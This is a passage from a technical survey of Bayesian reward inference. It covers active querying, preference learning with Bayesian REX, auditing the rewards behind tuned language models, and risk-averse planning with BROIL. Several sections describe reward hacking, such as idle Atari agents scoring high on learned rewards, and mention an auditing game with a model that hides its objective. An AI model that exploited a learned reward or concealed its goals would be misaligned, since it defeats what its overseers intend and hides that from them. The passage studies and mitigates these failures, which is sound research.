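Reward-EIG(s₀) = E[log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀)],

where the average is over reward functions r from the posterior and the demonstrations each would produce. For a single action at the lawn, this is 0.995 − 0.887, or the 0.11 bits in the table. In the jail it is zero.

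To estimate the expected information gain from a demonstration, the robot samples reward functions from the posterior and simulates demonstrations for each. It then compares each demonstration's probability under its own reward function with its average probability across the samples. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) reduced the work by running more simulations for the most promising states. This matched the performance of a uniform allocation with about half as many simulations. They also found that a whole trajectory was more useful than a single action, but less useful than the same number of separately chosen actions. Which to request therefore depends on how much effort each requires from the person.

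Reward-EIG suits the biologist, but a robot using it would ask for a demonstration at the shortcut, which gives 0.16 bits that have no effect on the robot's policy. For robots, Bajgar and colleagues propose PAC-EIG, which measures information about the robot's mistakes. It is named after the PAC criterion described earlier, which requires the regret to be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

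An obvious choice would be information about the total regret, but this can fail. Suppose one action is worth 0 and two others are worth +50 and −100, but the robot doesn't know which is which. It takes the safe action, and its regret is certain to be 50. No answer could provide information about a number the robot already knows, yet asking would clearly help. PAC-EIG instead compares the robot's choice π(s) with each alternative action a separately:

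regret(s, a) = max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}.

The choice is "correct" relative to a if this regret is zero, "approximately correct" if it is above zero but below ε(1 − γ), and "not correct" otherwise. The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because losses of up to ε(1 − γ) at every step add up to at most ε after discounting. PAC-EIG is the expected information gain about these labels for all states and actions. In the garden, it is 0.11 bits at the lawn and zero at the other two places.

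The labels don't record how far a mistake exceeds the threshold, so with a small ε, the ±2 and ±10 choices score the same in the example with two choices in a row. Basic PAC-EIG also gives states the robot rarely visits the same weight as those it visits often. On a 100-square grid with only two starting squares, basic PAC-EIG did no better than Reward-EIG or VaR. Bajgar and colleagues got much better results by multiplying each regret by the expected discounted number of visits to the state. On a 64-square grid where the task could start anywhere, Reward-EIG, PAC-EIG and VaR performed about equally well. All these tests used simulated demonstrators with a known β.

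### The PAC-EIG guarantee

Bajgar and colleagues prove that a robot using PAC-EIG cannot get stuck as it can with action entropy. If no policy yet meets the PAC criterion, and δ is at most one half, then some state offers an expected information gain of at least

EIG_min = δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|),

where |S| is the number of states. The expected number of queries before some policy meets the criterion is therefore at most h/EIG_min, where h is the largest possible initial entropy of the labels.

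The proof starts from the robot's policy having a regret of at least ε with probability greater than δ. Whenever the regret is that large, at least one state must have an immediate regret of at least ε(1 − γ). Since there are |S| states, some particular state must have an immediate regret that large with probability at least δ/|S|.

While it is learning, the robot picks the action most likely to be optimal in each state, so its choice is correct with probability at least 1/|A|. The robot must therefore assign non-negligible probability both to its action being the best one and to some alternative being better by at least ε(1 − γ). A Boltzmann-rational person would act differently in the two cases, so observing the person provides at least a minimum amount of information. Since the labels have finite entropy, the robot can gain this much information only a limited number of times.

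The following calculation gives the earlier bound of about two trillion queries for 64 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, β = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1.

- The threshold ε(1 − γ) is 0.01, so the squared term is (1 − exp(−0.02))² ≈ 0.00039.
- EIG_min is 0.1 × 0.00039 / (4 × 16 × 27 × 64) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).
- Each of the 64 × 4 × 3 = 768 labels has three possible values, so h is 768 × log 3 ≈ 844 nats.
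- The bound is 844 / (3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰), or about 2.4 trillion queries.

On the grid of 100 squares, the visit-weighted version of PAC-EIG met the same criterion within 50 queries, while the formula would allow about nine trillion. The formula assumes that every answer gives the least possible information, but an actual answer often reveals much larger differences in value and gives information about many states at once. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. It is useful for ruling out failures like the jail, but not for estimating how many demonstrations to plan for.

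They describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrations. Melo and Lopes had already proved a different one in 2013, for a finite set of N candidate reward functions. Their method identifies the right candidate with probability above 1 − δ after

t ≥ (1/λ) log(N/δ)

answers, where λ depends on the noise and on how well the queries separate the candidates. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, that is 93 answers. But the result needs a known limit on the noise, one best action per state, and candidates related closely enough for an answer in one state to say something about others. If every possible policy is a candidate, the last condition fails. PAC-EIG needs no such relation between states, and it bounds regret instead of requiring the robot to identify the right candidate.

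### Choosing the environment

No choice of state can distinguish two reward functions that predict the same behaviour everywhere in an environment. For that, the robot has to change the environment. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the transition probabilities T that solve

max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V^π(R, T)],

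where E is the average over reward functions R from the posterior. The robot finds the policy with the lowest expected regret in each available environment, then asks for a demonstration in the environment where even that policy has the highest expected regret. Impossible tasks are not attractive under this rule, because if nobody can do well, the regret is low.

In the washing example, suppose the true and the shaped rewards are equally probable. In the old town, the same policy is best for both, so the expected regret is zero. In the rainy town, the policy with the lowest expected regret is to keep hanging the washing out, which has an expected regret of about 1.3. The rule therefore selects the rainy town. If the person used the dryer there even once, that would nearly rule out the shaped rewards, under which they would use it less than once in a million washdays.

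Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the rule in a maze with three goal squares and patches of lava. The robot could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava. In a fixed maze the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the robot never learned of the others. The robot also missed some goals when the mazes were random, and some of the random mazes had no solution.

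For larger tasks, they replaced the posterior with a single estimate from each environment, using a neural-network method called adversarial IRL. The table shows performance in new environments after 50 demonstrations, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100. Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer are simulated moving bodies, and their environments differ in gravity and body shape.

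| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying actions directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Using several environments improved the learned reward in nearly every case. The evidence that choosing them carefully helps is weaker, because random selection did slightly better on two of the four tasks, though the differences were within statistical error. The computation needed to choose environments also grows with the square of the number of rounds.

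### When a language-model assistant should ask

Language-model assistants must also choose what to ask when a user's request is ambiguous. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) to imitate a Bayesian program that asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In one task, the program had to infer how much a simulated user valued each of eight film attributes. It could ask ten questions, each comparing two films, before recommending one of 40 others. The language model learned to write down its current estimate of the user's preferences before acting on it.

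On a scale where 0 is the user's favourite film and 1 the least favourite, the average recommendation improved from 0.50 to 0.10. The Bayesian program itself scored 0.07, and the best language model previously reported on the benchmark scored 0.16. The skill did not carry over to types of task missing from the training data. The program had a fixed number of questions to ask, so it never had to decide whether a question was worth the user's time.

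That decision is the subject of Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant, REVOIR, asks a question only if

E[value of acting after the answer] − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now.

In the lawn example, acting now is worth 0.39 and acting after an error-free answer is worth 1.68, so the robot should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 1.29.

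REVOIR uses a language model for each part of the calculation. The model generates several interpretations of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then generates candidate questions, simulates the user's answer under each interpretation, updates the scores, and estimates how good the resulting action would be. If the user can correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR also counts the net value of that correction in favour of acting now.

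Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, versions that used information gain or an uncertainty threshold were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the most accurate method. In a comparison using a smaller model, it was also the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell when corrections were allowed. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think did not have this effect, and at higher reasoning settings they asked very few clarifying questions.

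The second test was closer to the household robot. The assistant had to plan cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or wanting drinks served first.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 56–59% |
| REVOIR, without examples | 50–52% |
| Model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions | 44% |

With examples, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. Without them, it nearly matched an assistant that always asked, while asking about one eleventh as many questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, so REVOIR mostly refrained from asking because it predicted that the answers would make little difference, not because of the penalty.

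REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of a series of questions, as expected myopic gain does after two crossings of the lawn. It also had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, whereas a real assistant may discover halfway through that it needs to ask something. The users in both tests were simulated. In 72 of 89 cases checked from the factual questions, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer.

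## Learning reward posteriors from rankings and from language model outputs

Users of the film-recommendation program in the previous section compared two films instead of demonstrating anything. Comparisons are often easier to give than demonstrations, and inferring a posterior over rewards from them takes much less computation.

### The Bradley-Terry likelihood

The standard model of a comparison is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Suppose a person sees two recorded trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂. The probability that they prefer the second is

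P(τ₂ preferred | R) = exp(βR(τ₂)) / (exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))),

where R(τ) is the return of the recorded trajectory. This is the Boltzmann model with whole recordings in place of single actions.

Learning from comparisons instead of demonstrations removes planning from the inference. The likelihood of a demonstration depends on Q-values, which a planner has to compute, whereas a comparison only requires adding up the rewards along two recorded trajectories.

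On the lawn the two likelihoods agree, because each route is a single action. If the owner prefers a recording of a crossing to one of a detour, the probability of harm falls to 0.16, as it does after one crossing. The likelihoods can differ in the washing example. Suppose one recording shows someone using the dryer, for a return of 5, and the other shows someone hanging the washing out, leaving it for two days and then fetching it in, for a return of 4.83. With β = 1, a person comparing the two prefers the dryer recording with probability 0.54, even though hanging the washing out has the higher Q-value.

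Comparisons can also separate reward functions that demonstrations cannot. For example, a person might compare a recording of someone fetching dry washing in from the line with one of someone putting a wet basket through the dryer. Under the true rewards the returns are 8 and 5, so the person prefers the first recording with probability 0.95. Under the shaped rewards from the first section the returns are −2 and 3, and that probability is 0.007. One answer nearly settles which reward function is right, which no number of demonstrations could do, because the potentials cancel only when both recordings start in the same state. But this works only if the person judges each recording by the rewards in it, and not by how much of the job was already done at the start.

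### Bayesian REX

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, used this likelihood to infer rewards for Atari games from screen images. Their method, Bayesian REX (reward extrapolation), has five steps.

1. Take 12 recorded games, none of them played especially well, and rank them. This gives 66 pairs.
2. Train a neural network to compress each screen into 64 numbers, the features φ(s). The training tasks are to predict the action between two screens, the features of later screens, the time between two screens and which of two games ranks higher, and to reconstruct the image.
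3. Freeze the network, and let the reward be a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with the length of w fixed at 1.
4. Add up the features over each recorded game to get a total Φ(τ). The return of that game under any weights is then w·Φ(τ).
5. Sample the weights w by MCMC, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

After step 4, computing the returns for a new candidate takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours on a powerful graphics card for one sample, because it must first train a game-playing agent.

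The same shortcut gives a lower bound on any policy's return. Brown and colleagues run the policy 100 times and average its feature totals to get Φ(π). If each row of a matrix W holds one sampled set of weights, the product WΦ(π) lists the policy's return under every sampled reward function. The 5th percentile of these returns is the lower bound, a form of value at risk.

The earlier bounds were on regret. Computing regret requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward function, which would make planning necessary again. A bound on return can rank policies but can't show how much better the best policy would do. In the lawn example, going round has a bound of 0 whatever the evidence, although it may be missing a reward of 2. The bound on return is also a plain percentile, with no allowance for sampling error.

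The table gives average game scores for agents trained on the inferred rewards. T-REX is an earlier method that fits one reward function to the same rankings, and GAIL imitates demonstrations directly.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
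| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in every game, which is possible because a ranking shows which direction improves play. The mean reward was also the safer choice here, since it did slightly worse than the most probable reward in two games but much better in Enduro.

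Rankings need a spread of good and bad behaviour to be informative. In small grids, Bayesian REX had an average regret of 0.006 with 20 ranked random trajectories, compared with 0.009 for ordinary Bayesian IRL with 20 optimal demonstrations. With only two trajectories, and so one comparison, its regret was 1.78, compared with 0.044 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. When all the demonstrations were optimal and Brown and colleagues could only rank them above random play, Bayesian REX's regret stopped falling at 0.034, while ordinary Bayesian IRL reached 0.006.

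### Policies that exploit the learned reward

An agent can sometimes collect a high learned reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. In several Atari games, a player who presses no buttons survives until the emulator times out after about 100,000 steps. If the learned reward is slightly positive at each step, this player accumulates a high total reward. Brown and colleagues checked whether their bounds would reveal this kind of reward hacking.

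| Game | Policy | True score | Mean predicted return | 5th-percentile return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained player | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557 |
| Breakout | Partly trained player | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained player | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
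| Seaquest | Does nothing | 0 | 2,472 | 843 |

The bound worked in Beam Rider. In Breakout it was higher for doing nothing than for a weak player who averaged 1.9 points, and it was by far the lowest for the best policy, whose play was unlike anything in the demonstrations. In Seaquest it failed completely and was 33 times as high for doing nothing as for competent play.

The Seaquest figures suggest that this is because the learned reward was little more than a count of time steps. The mean predicted return is about 0.025 per step both for the competent player and for doing nothing. Better games last longer, and survival time explained the rankings well enough that at least 95% of the sampled reward functions gave doing nothing a positive return.

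In Seaquest, ranking one recording of the idle player below the others corrected the result and lowered the idle player's 5th-percentile return to −578. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added rankings that placed the idle player low and the high scorer high, which raised the high scorer's bound from −370 to 289. Such corrections work well, but they require someone to suspect the exploit beforehand.

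In another Beam Rider test, an agent trained on the most probable learned reward scored 649 over 2,000 steps, while an agent trained on the real game score scored 2,135. The bound ranked them in the opposite order, at 38.1 and 19.5 respectively. It did identify a cruder exploit, in which the ship moves back and forth between the enemies' firing lanes, as worse than both.

### What fixed features leave out

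The posterior in Bayesian REX covers the 64 weights and treats the features as certain. If the features don't capture something, no choice of weights can give it a value, so every posterior sample will leave it out of the reward.

Suppose the robot's features record that it has left the path but not what surface it is on. The lawn and the flower bed then have the same features, and after two crossings of the lawn the robot would put the probability that crossing the bed is harmful at 0.035. With separate features and independent priors, that probability would still be 0.5. The missing feature makes the robot overconfident, and inspecting the posterior would not reveal the error.

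The Atari results show that performance can depend heavily on the features. With the same 12 games, leaving the ranking task out of the network's training cut the Beam Rider scores from over 5,500 to under 200. A posterior over the weights alone does not capture this variation. Using the rankings both to train the features and to determine the weights also counts them twice, which makes the posterior narrower than the evidence justifies.

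Brown and colleagues also trained five separate networks, each with its own features. When policies were ranked by the 5th percentile of the networks' predictions, doing nothing came last in four of the five games, including Breakout and Seaquest. But the ensemble was inaccurate on ordinary play. In Beam Rider, its 5th-percentile bound was lower for a player who scored over 2,600 than for one who scored about 450.

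Fixed features are now common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices with the Bradley-Terry likelihood, and the language model then trains to score highly on it. An ordinary reward model returns a score with no measure of uncertainty. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds one by fitting a Gaussian over about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the features as random too. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that the labels also lose information, because preferences held with 51% and 99% confidence usually become the same label.

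### Inferring what a language model was trained to do

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a posterior over the reward function from the behaviour of a trained model, reversing the direction of RLHF, which uses preferences to train a model. In their main experiment, they trained language models to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave each tuned model and its original baseline the same prompts and recorded continuations of about 20 tokens (short pieces of text).

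Nobody compares these outputs. Bou and colleagues assume that the tuned model's output is the preferred one in every pair. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, show when this is justified. RLHF normally includes a penalty, with some weight c, for moving away from the baseline. If training finds the exact optimum, the tuned model produces an output o with probability

P_tuned(o) ∝ P_base(o) × exp(R(o)/c).

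Now take one output from each model and shuffle them. The odds that output a is the tuned model's, and b the baseline's, are

[P_tuned(a)/P_base(a)] / [P_tuned(b)/P_base(b)] = exp((R(a) − R(b))/c).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1/c. For example, if training doubled the probability of a and halved that of b, the odds favour a by 4 to 1. The formula also shows that the pairs carry information only about what training changed, so an aim that the baseline already had and that tuning left alone won't appear in the inferred reward.

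Bou and colleagues use a linear reward, R(o) = θ·φ(o), where the features φ(o) are averages of the language model's internal activations. Each weight has an independent Gaussian prior centred on zero. They approximate the posterior with independent Gaussians, which they fit by maximising the evidence lower bound. The fitting takes five rounds, each with a fifth of the data, and the posterior from one round is the prior for the next.

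They measured the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which here is the sum of the weights' log variances and falls as the posterior contracts. They repeated the inference for helpfulness, with a different reward model as the known answer. AUROC in the table is the probability that the inferred reward ranks a random good text above a random bad one, so guessing would score 0.5.

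| Measure | Toxicity, 1B model | Toxicity, 8B model | Helpfulness, 1B model | Helpfulness, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75% | 77% | 73% | 73% |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error on single texts | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

The inferred reward detects toxicity well, especially with the larger model, but helpfulness only moderately well. The calibration of the pairwise predictions is harder to judge. Bou and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, of 0.053 for toxicity with the smaller model. But every pair ranked the wrong way contributes at least 0.25, so a method that gets a quarter of pairs wrong can't score below about 0.062. The reported accuracy and Brier score therefore can't come from the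 same predictions. The probabilities were rescaled before calibration was measured, which may explain the discrepancy.

### What a contracting posterior shows

Bou and colleagues treat the steady fall in the log-determinant as direct evidence that ambiguity about the reward is shrinking, and suggest that a rise would indicate conflicting data or a wrong model. The mathematics of their approximation doesn't support this interpretation.

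According to *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017), the precision of a fitted Gaussian (the inverse of its variance) approaches the average curvature of the negative log of prior times likelihood. For independent Gaussians and the Bradley-Terry likelihood, the precision of weight i at the best fit is

1/σᵢ² = 1/σ²(prior) + α² Σ E[p(1 − p)] (Δφᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the pairs, α plays the part of the rationality coefficient, p is the predicted probability that the tuned output wins and Δφᵢ is the difference between the two outputs in feature i. Nothing in the sum can be negative, and p(1 − p) is the same whichever output carries the label "preferred". The posterior therefore contracts in every round, even if the labels are random. An expansion could only mean that the optimiser had not finished.

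Random labels can even produce a narrower posterior than consistent ones. Suppose there is a single weight with a prior standard deviation of 1, α = 1, and 100 pairs of items, with the items in each pair differing by 1 in the feature. If the labels split evenly, p stays near 0.5, each pair adds about 0.25 to the precision, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.2. If all 100 labels agree, p is close to 1, each pair adds much less, and the standard deviation is about 0.5.

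The independent Gaussians also understate the kind of ambiguity that matters most. Suppose insults and swear words always occur together in the data, so no pair can show which of them the reward penalises. In the true posterior, the difference between the two weights keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.4, however much data arrives. After the same 100 pairs with evenly split labels, the fitted posterior gives the difference a standard deviation of about 0.3, which wrongly implies that the data have nearly settled the question.

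The same warning follows from more general theory. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that when the true distribution lies outside the model, the posterior still concentrates on the points in the model closest to that distribution in KL divergence. Classical theory describes how posteriors approach a Gaussian shape as data accumulate. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) extends it to log-concave likelihoods, such as the linear Bradley-Terry likelihood, including when the model is wrong.

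The experiments agree with the theory. With the smaller model, moving from one round to five lowered the log-determinant from −196 to −897, while the share of pairs ranked correctly went from 76% to 75%. By Bayes' rule, dividing the same data into rounds does not change the exact posterior, so the extra contraction must come from additional data or from the approximation. Comparing log-determinants across model sizes is also misleading, because the log-determinant is a sum over all the weights. The larger model's posterior has the lower log-determinant, but if there is one weight per hidden unit (2,048 in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger), its typical standard deviation per weight is higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.80.

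### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar text

Bou and colleagues also split the uncertainty of each prediction into noise in the data and ignorance of the reward. As with Reward-EIG, the noise is the entropy that would remain if the reward were known, and the ignorance is the rest. For single texts in the toxicity task, the total entropy, which can be at most 0.69 nats, fell only from about 0.64 to 0.57 over the five rounds, and by the end only about 0.07 of it was ignorance. They conclude that many texts are inherently ambiguous. But the method measures only ignorance about which linear reward function is correct. If toxicity depends on something that no linear function of the features can express, the method will also count the resulting errors as noise.

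The uncertainty is more useful for spotting unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some of the prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the affected outputs from the clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with at most 0.71 for the mean reward and 0.58 for the toxicity classifier. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. This correlation is nearly automatic for a linear reward, because the variance, Σσᵢ²φᵢ², is itself a kind of distance from the average text, so it would flag much the same outputs even if the inferred reward were wrong.

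### The retraining test

Bou and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by training the baseline model again with the posterior mean as the reward and comparing the result with training on the original classifier. The mean from the second or any later round reduced toxicity on held-out prompts about as much as the classifier did. With the first-round mean, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", and its final toxicity was worse.

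This shows that the later rounds produced a usable reward for the task. Training used only the posterior's mean, so the improvement after the first round came from a better estimate, not greater certainty, and the result doesn't test the posterior's width. The test also used the same kind of prompts and the same baseline as the inference. The shaped washing rewards would pass an equivalent test in the old town but fail in the rainy one.

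Beigi and colleagues obtained similar results with a more flexible reward, a neural network that returns a single estimate. Their reconstructions of five known reward models had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the originals. Models trained on the reconstructions won 48% of comparisons against the models they were meant to reproduce, where 50% would mean no difference. They state that their method does not need to recover the exact training reward, since several rewards can explain the same behaviour.

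### Limits as an audit

The Auditor treats each output as a complete task, so it cannot represent an aim that a model pursues over a long conversation or a series of actions. In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues criticise existing methods for assuming, even within a single sentence, that the reward arrives only at the end, and for modelling the difference between two outputs instead of the reward of each.

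The Auditor's reward also depends only on the output, not on the prompt. Toxicity can usually be judged from the output alone, but whether an answer is helpful depends on the question, which may be one reason helpfulness scored only 0.70. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward on fixed features is restrictive and that weak features can hide the structure of a task. They propose non-linear rewards and priors under which only a few features matter.

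The benchmark is also easier than a real audit. Bou and colleagues chose the training reward, knew that it concerned toxicity, and could check every result against the classifier. The published version of *The Alignment Auditor* (2026) offers the framework to regulators and safety teams for verifying "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve", but those users would have no known reward to check their results against. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a test closer to that situation, an auditing game built around a model with a concealed objective. In one technique, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation as well as its own, and the simulated user sometimes revealed information that the assistant would not.

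## Planning cautiously when the reward is uncertain

A robot that plans with the mean of its posterior over reward functions ignores how widely the possible rewards are spread, so being uncertain does not by itself make it cautious. After one crossing of the lawn, crossing has a higher mean return than going round (0.39 against 0), but in the worst 10% of cases its return is −8, while that of going round is still 0. A cautious robot needs an objective that gives these cases extra weight.

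### Mixing the average with the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose such an objective, known as BROIL. The robot chooses the policy that maximises

λ × E[return] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[return],

where CVaR is now the average return, instead of the average regret, in the worst 1 − α of cases. With λ = 1 the robot plans with the mean reward, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail.

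With α = 0.9, the objective for crossing the lawn after one crossing is 0.39λ − 8(1 − λ). Going round has a value of zero, so the robot crosses only if λ is greater than 0.953. After more crossings, it would cross at lower values of λ.

| Crossings seen | Mean return of crossing | Average of worst 10% | Robot crosses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | −8.00 | never |
| 1 | 0.39 | −8.00 | λ > 0.953 |
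| 2 | 1.65 | −1.54 | λ > 0.483 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 1.30 | λ has any value |

A robot that planned for the worst possible reward function would never cross, because the probability of harm never reaches exactly zero.

Finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, but CVaR is easier to optimise because it can be written as

CVaR(X) = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)].

After two crossings, for example, the best σ is 2, and the formula gives 2 − (0.0354 × 10)/0.1 = −1.54.

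Brown and colleagues use this formula to turn the whole problem into a linear program. Its main variables are u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's return under a sampled reward function Rᵢ is then Gᵢ = Σ u(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a), which is linear in u. With N equally probable samples, the program is to maximise

λ × Σ Gᵢ/N + (1 − λ) × [σ − Σ zᵢ / (N(1 − α))]

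subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − Gᵢ, zᵢ ≥ 0, u(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

Σ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′).

Each zᵢ is the amount by which a return falls short of σ. The last constraint makes the number of visits to a state equal the probability of starting there, p₀(s), plus the discounted number of arrivals from other states. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a)/Σ u(s, b), where the sum is over all actions b. Once the reward samples were available, a laptop solved a 3,600-state grid in about two minutes.

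Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on the problem of when a factory should replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the cost has a long tail that grows over the machine's four stages of wear. With α = 0.99, the best policy never replaces anything when λ = 1. When λ = 0, it always replaces parts in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the tail with only a small loss in average return. However, the tail estimate is much less reliable than the average, because the worst 1% contained only 20 of the 2,000 sampled reward functions.

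The second test was a grid of white and red squares with unknown costs. The single demonstration stayed on white squares and never visited one corner, where the shortest way out crosses red squares. Starting from that corner with λ = 1, the robot took the shortcut. With λ = 0, it still crossed one red square, because white squares might be costly too and a detour would cross more of them. Brown and colleagues also tried replacing the robot's return with its return minus the demonstrator's, and with λ = 0 the robot then avoided red completely.

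BROIL did better than a maximum entropy policy and a fully adversarial method, but Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same posterior samples that BROIL had optimised against. The result shows that the choice of objective matters, but not that BROIL's policies would be safer under a person's true reward. A poor posterior also weakens the method. Risk-averse policies based on QVIRL's Gaussian posterior, for example, were less successful.

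### Cautious policies for larger tasks

The linear program needs a finite set of states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) introduces PG-BROIL, which needs neither and improves a policy through repeated trials.

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Add up the rewards along these trajectories under every sampled reward function, to get a return vᵢ for each.
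3. Find σ by trying each vᵢ in the CVaR formula.
4. Make actions more probable if they did better than expected. In this calculation, multiply each reward function's posterior probability by λ, or by λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if vᵢ is no higher than σ.

With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, the multipliers are 0.8 and 4.8, so reward functions under which the policy currently does badly count six times as much as the others. The method needs no more trajectories than ordinary policy-gradient training, because it scores the same trajectories under every reward function.

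In one test, a simulated robot could take a shortcut through a grey region, where the extra reward was +5 on average but −500 with a probability of 5%. The robot took the shortcut when λ was high and the longer path when λ was low. But λ = 0 gave both a worse average and a worse tail than λ = 0.2, because training on the tail alone became unstable.

Javed and colleagues also used Bayesian REX to infer posteriors from a few ranked demonstrations. They compared PG-BROIL with planning for the posterior mean reward and planning for a single reward estimate. In one task, a robot collected rubbish while avoiding a border region. In the other, a robot arm had to reach a target without entering a region the demonstrations never showed.

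| Measure | PG-BROIL | Posterior mean | Single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish collected | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Steps in the border region | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Arm: steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 | 16.8 |
| Arm: steps in the uncertain region | 1.7 | 13.5 | 28.4 |

In these tasks, caution improved performance. Under the mean reward in the rubbish task, standing on safe white ground scored about as well as collecting rubbish, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Many individual reward functions in the posterior penalised white ground, so a policy that also had to do well under those could not just stand still. This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's proof that optimising the mean reward gives the highest expected return. That return is an average over the posterior, whereas each test had one true reward function, which the mean happened to represent badly.

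PG-BROIL also scored 23.9 in an Atari boxing game, where no other method scored above 1.7. However, Javed and colleagues reported results for the best λ on each task, 0.8 for rubbish and 0.3 for boxing. A user who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose λ this way.

### A written reward as evidence

In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer the intended reward function, w, from the one a designer wrote, w̃. They assume that the designer tends to write functions that work well in the environment they have in mind:

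P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × expected return under w of a robot that follows w̃ in that environment).

Suppose a designer thinking only of the first garden chooses between two formulas, one that makes the robot cross the lawn and one that makes it go round. With β = 0.25, choosing the first formula gives the same evidence as crossing the lawn once, so the probability of harm falls to 0.16. Like a demonstration, the formula gives no evidence about flower beds, even if it assigns them a number.

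Normalising the likelihood generally requires planning for every formula the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a random sample of formulas or treat the written formula as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

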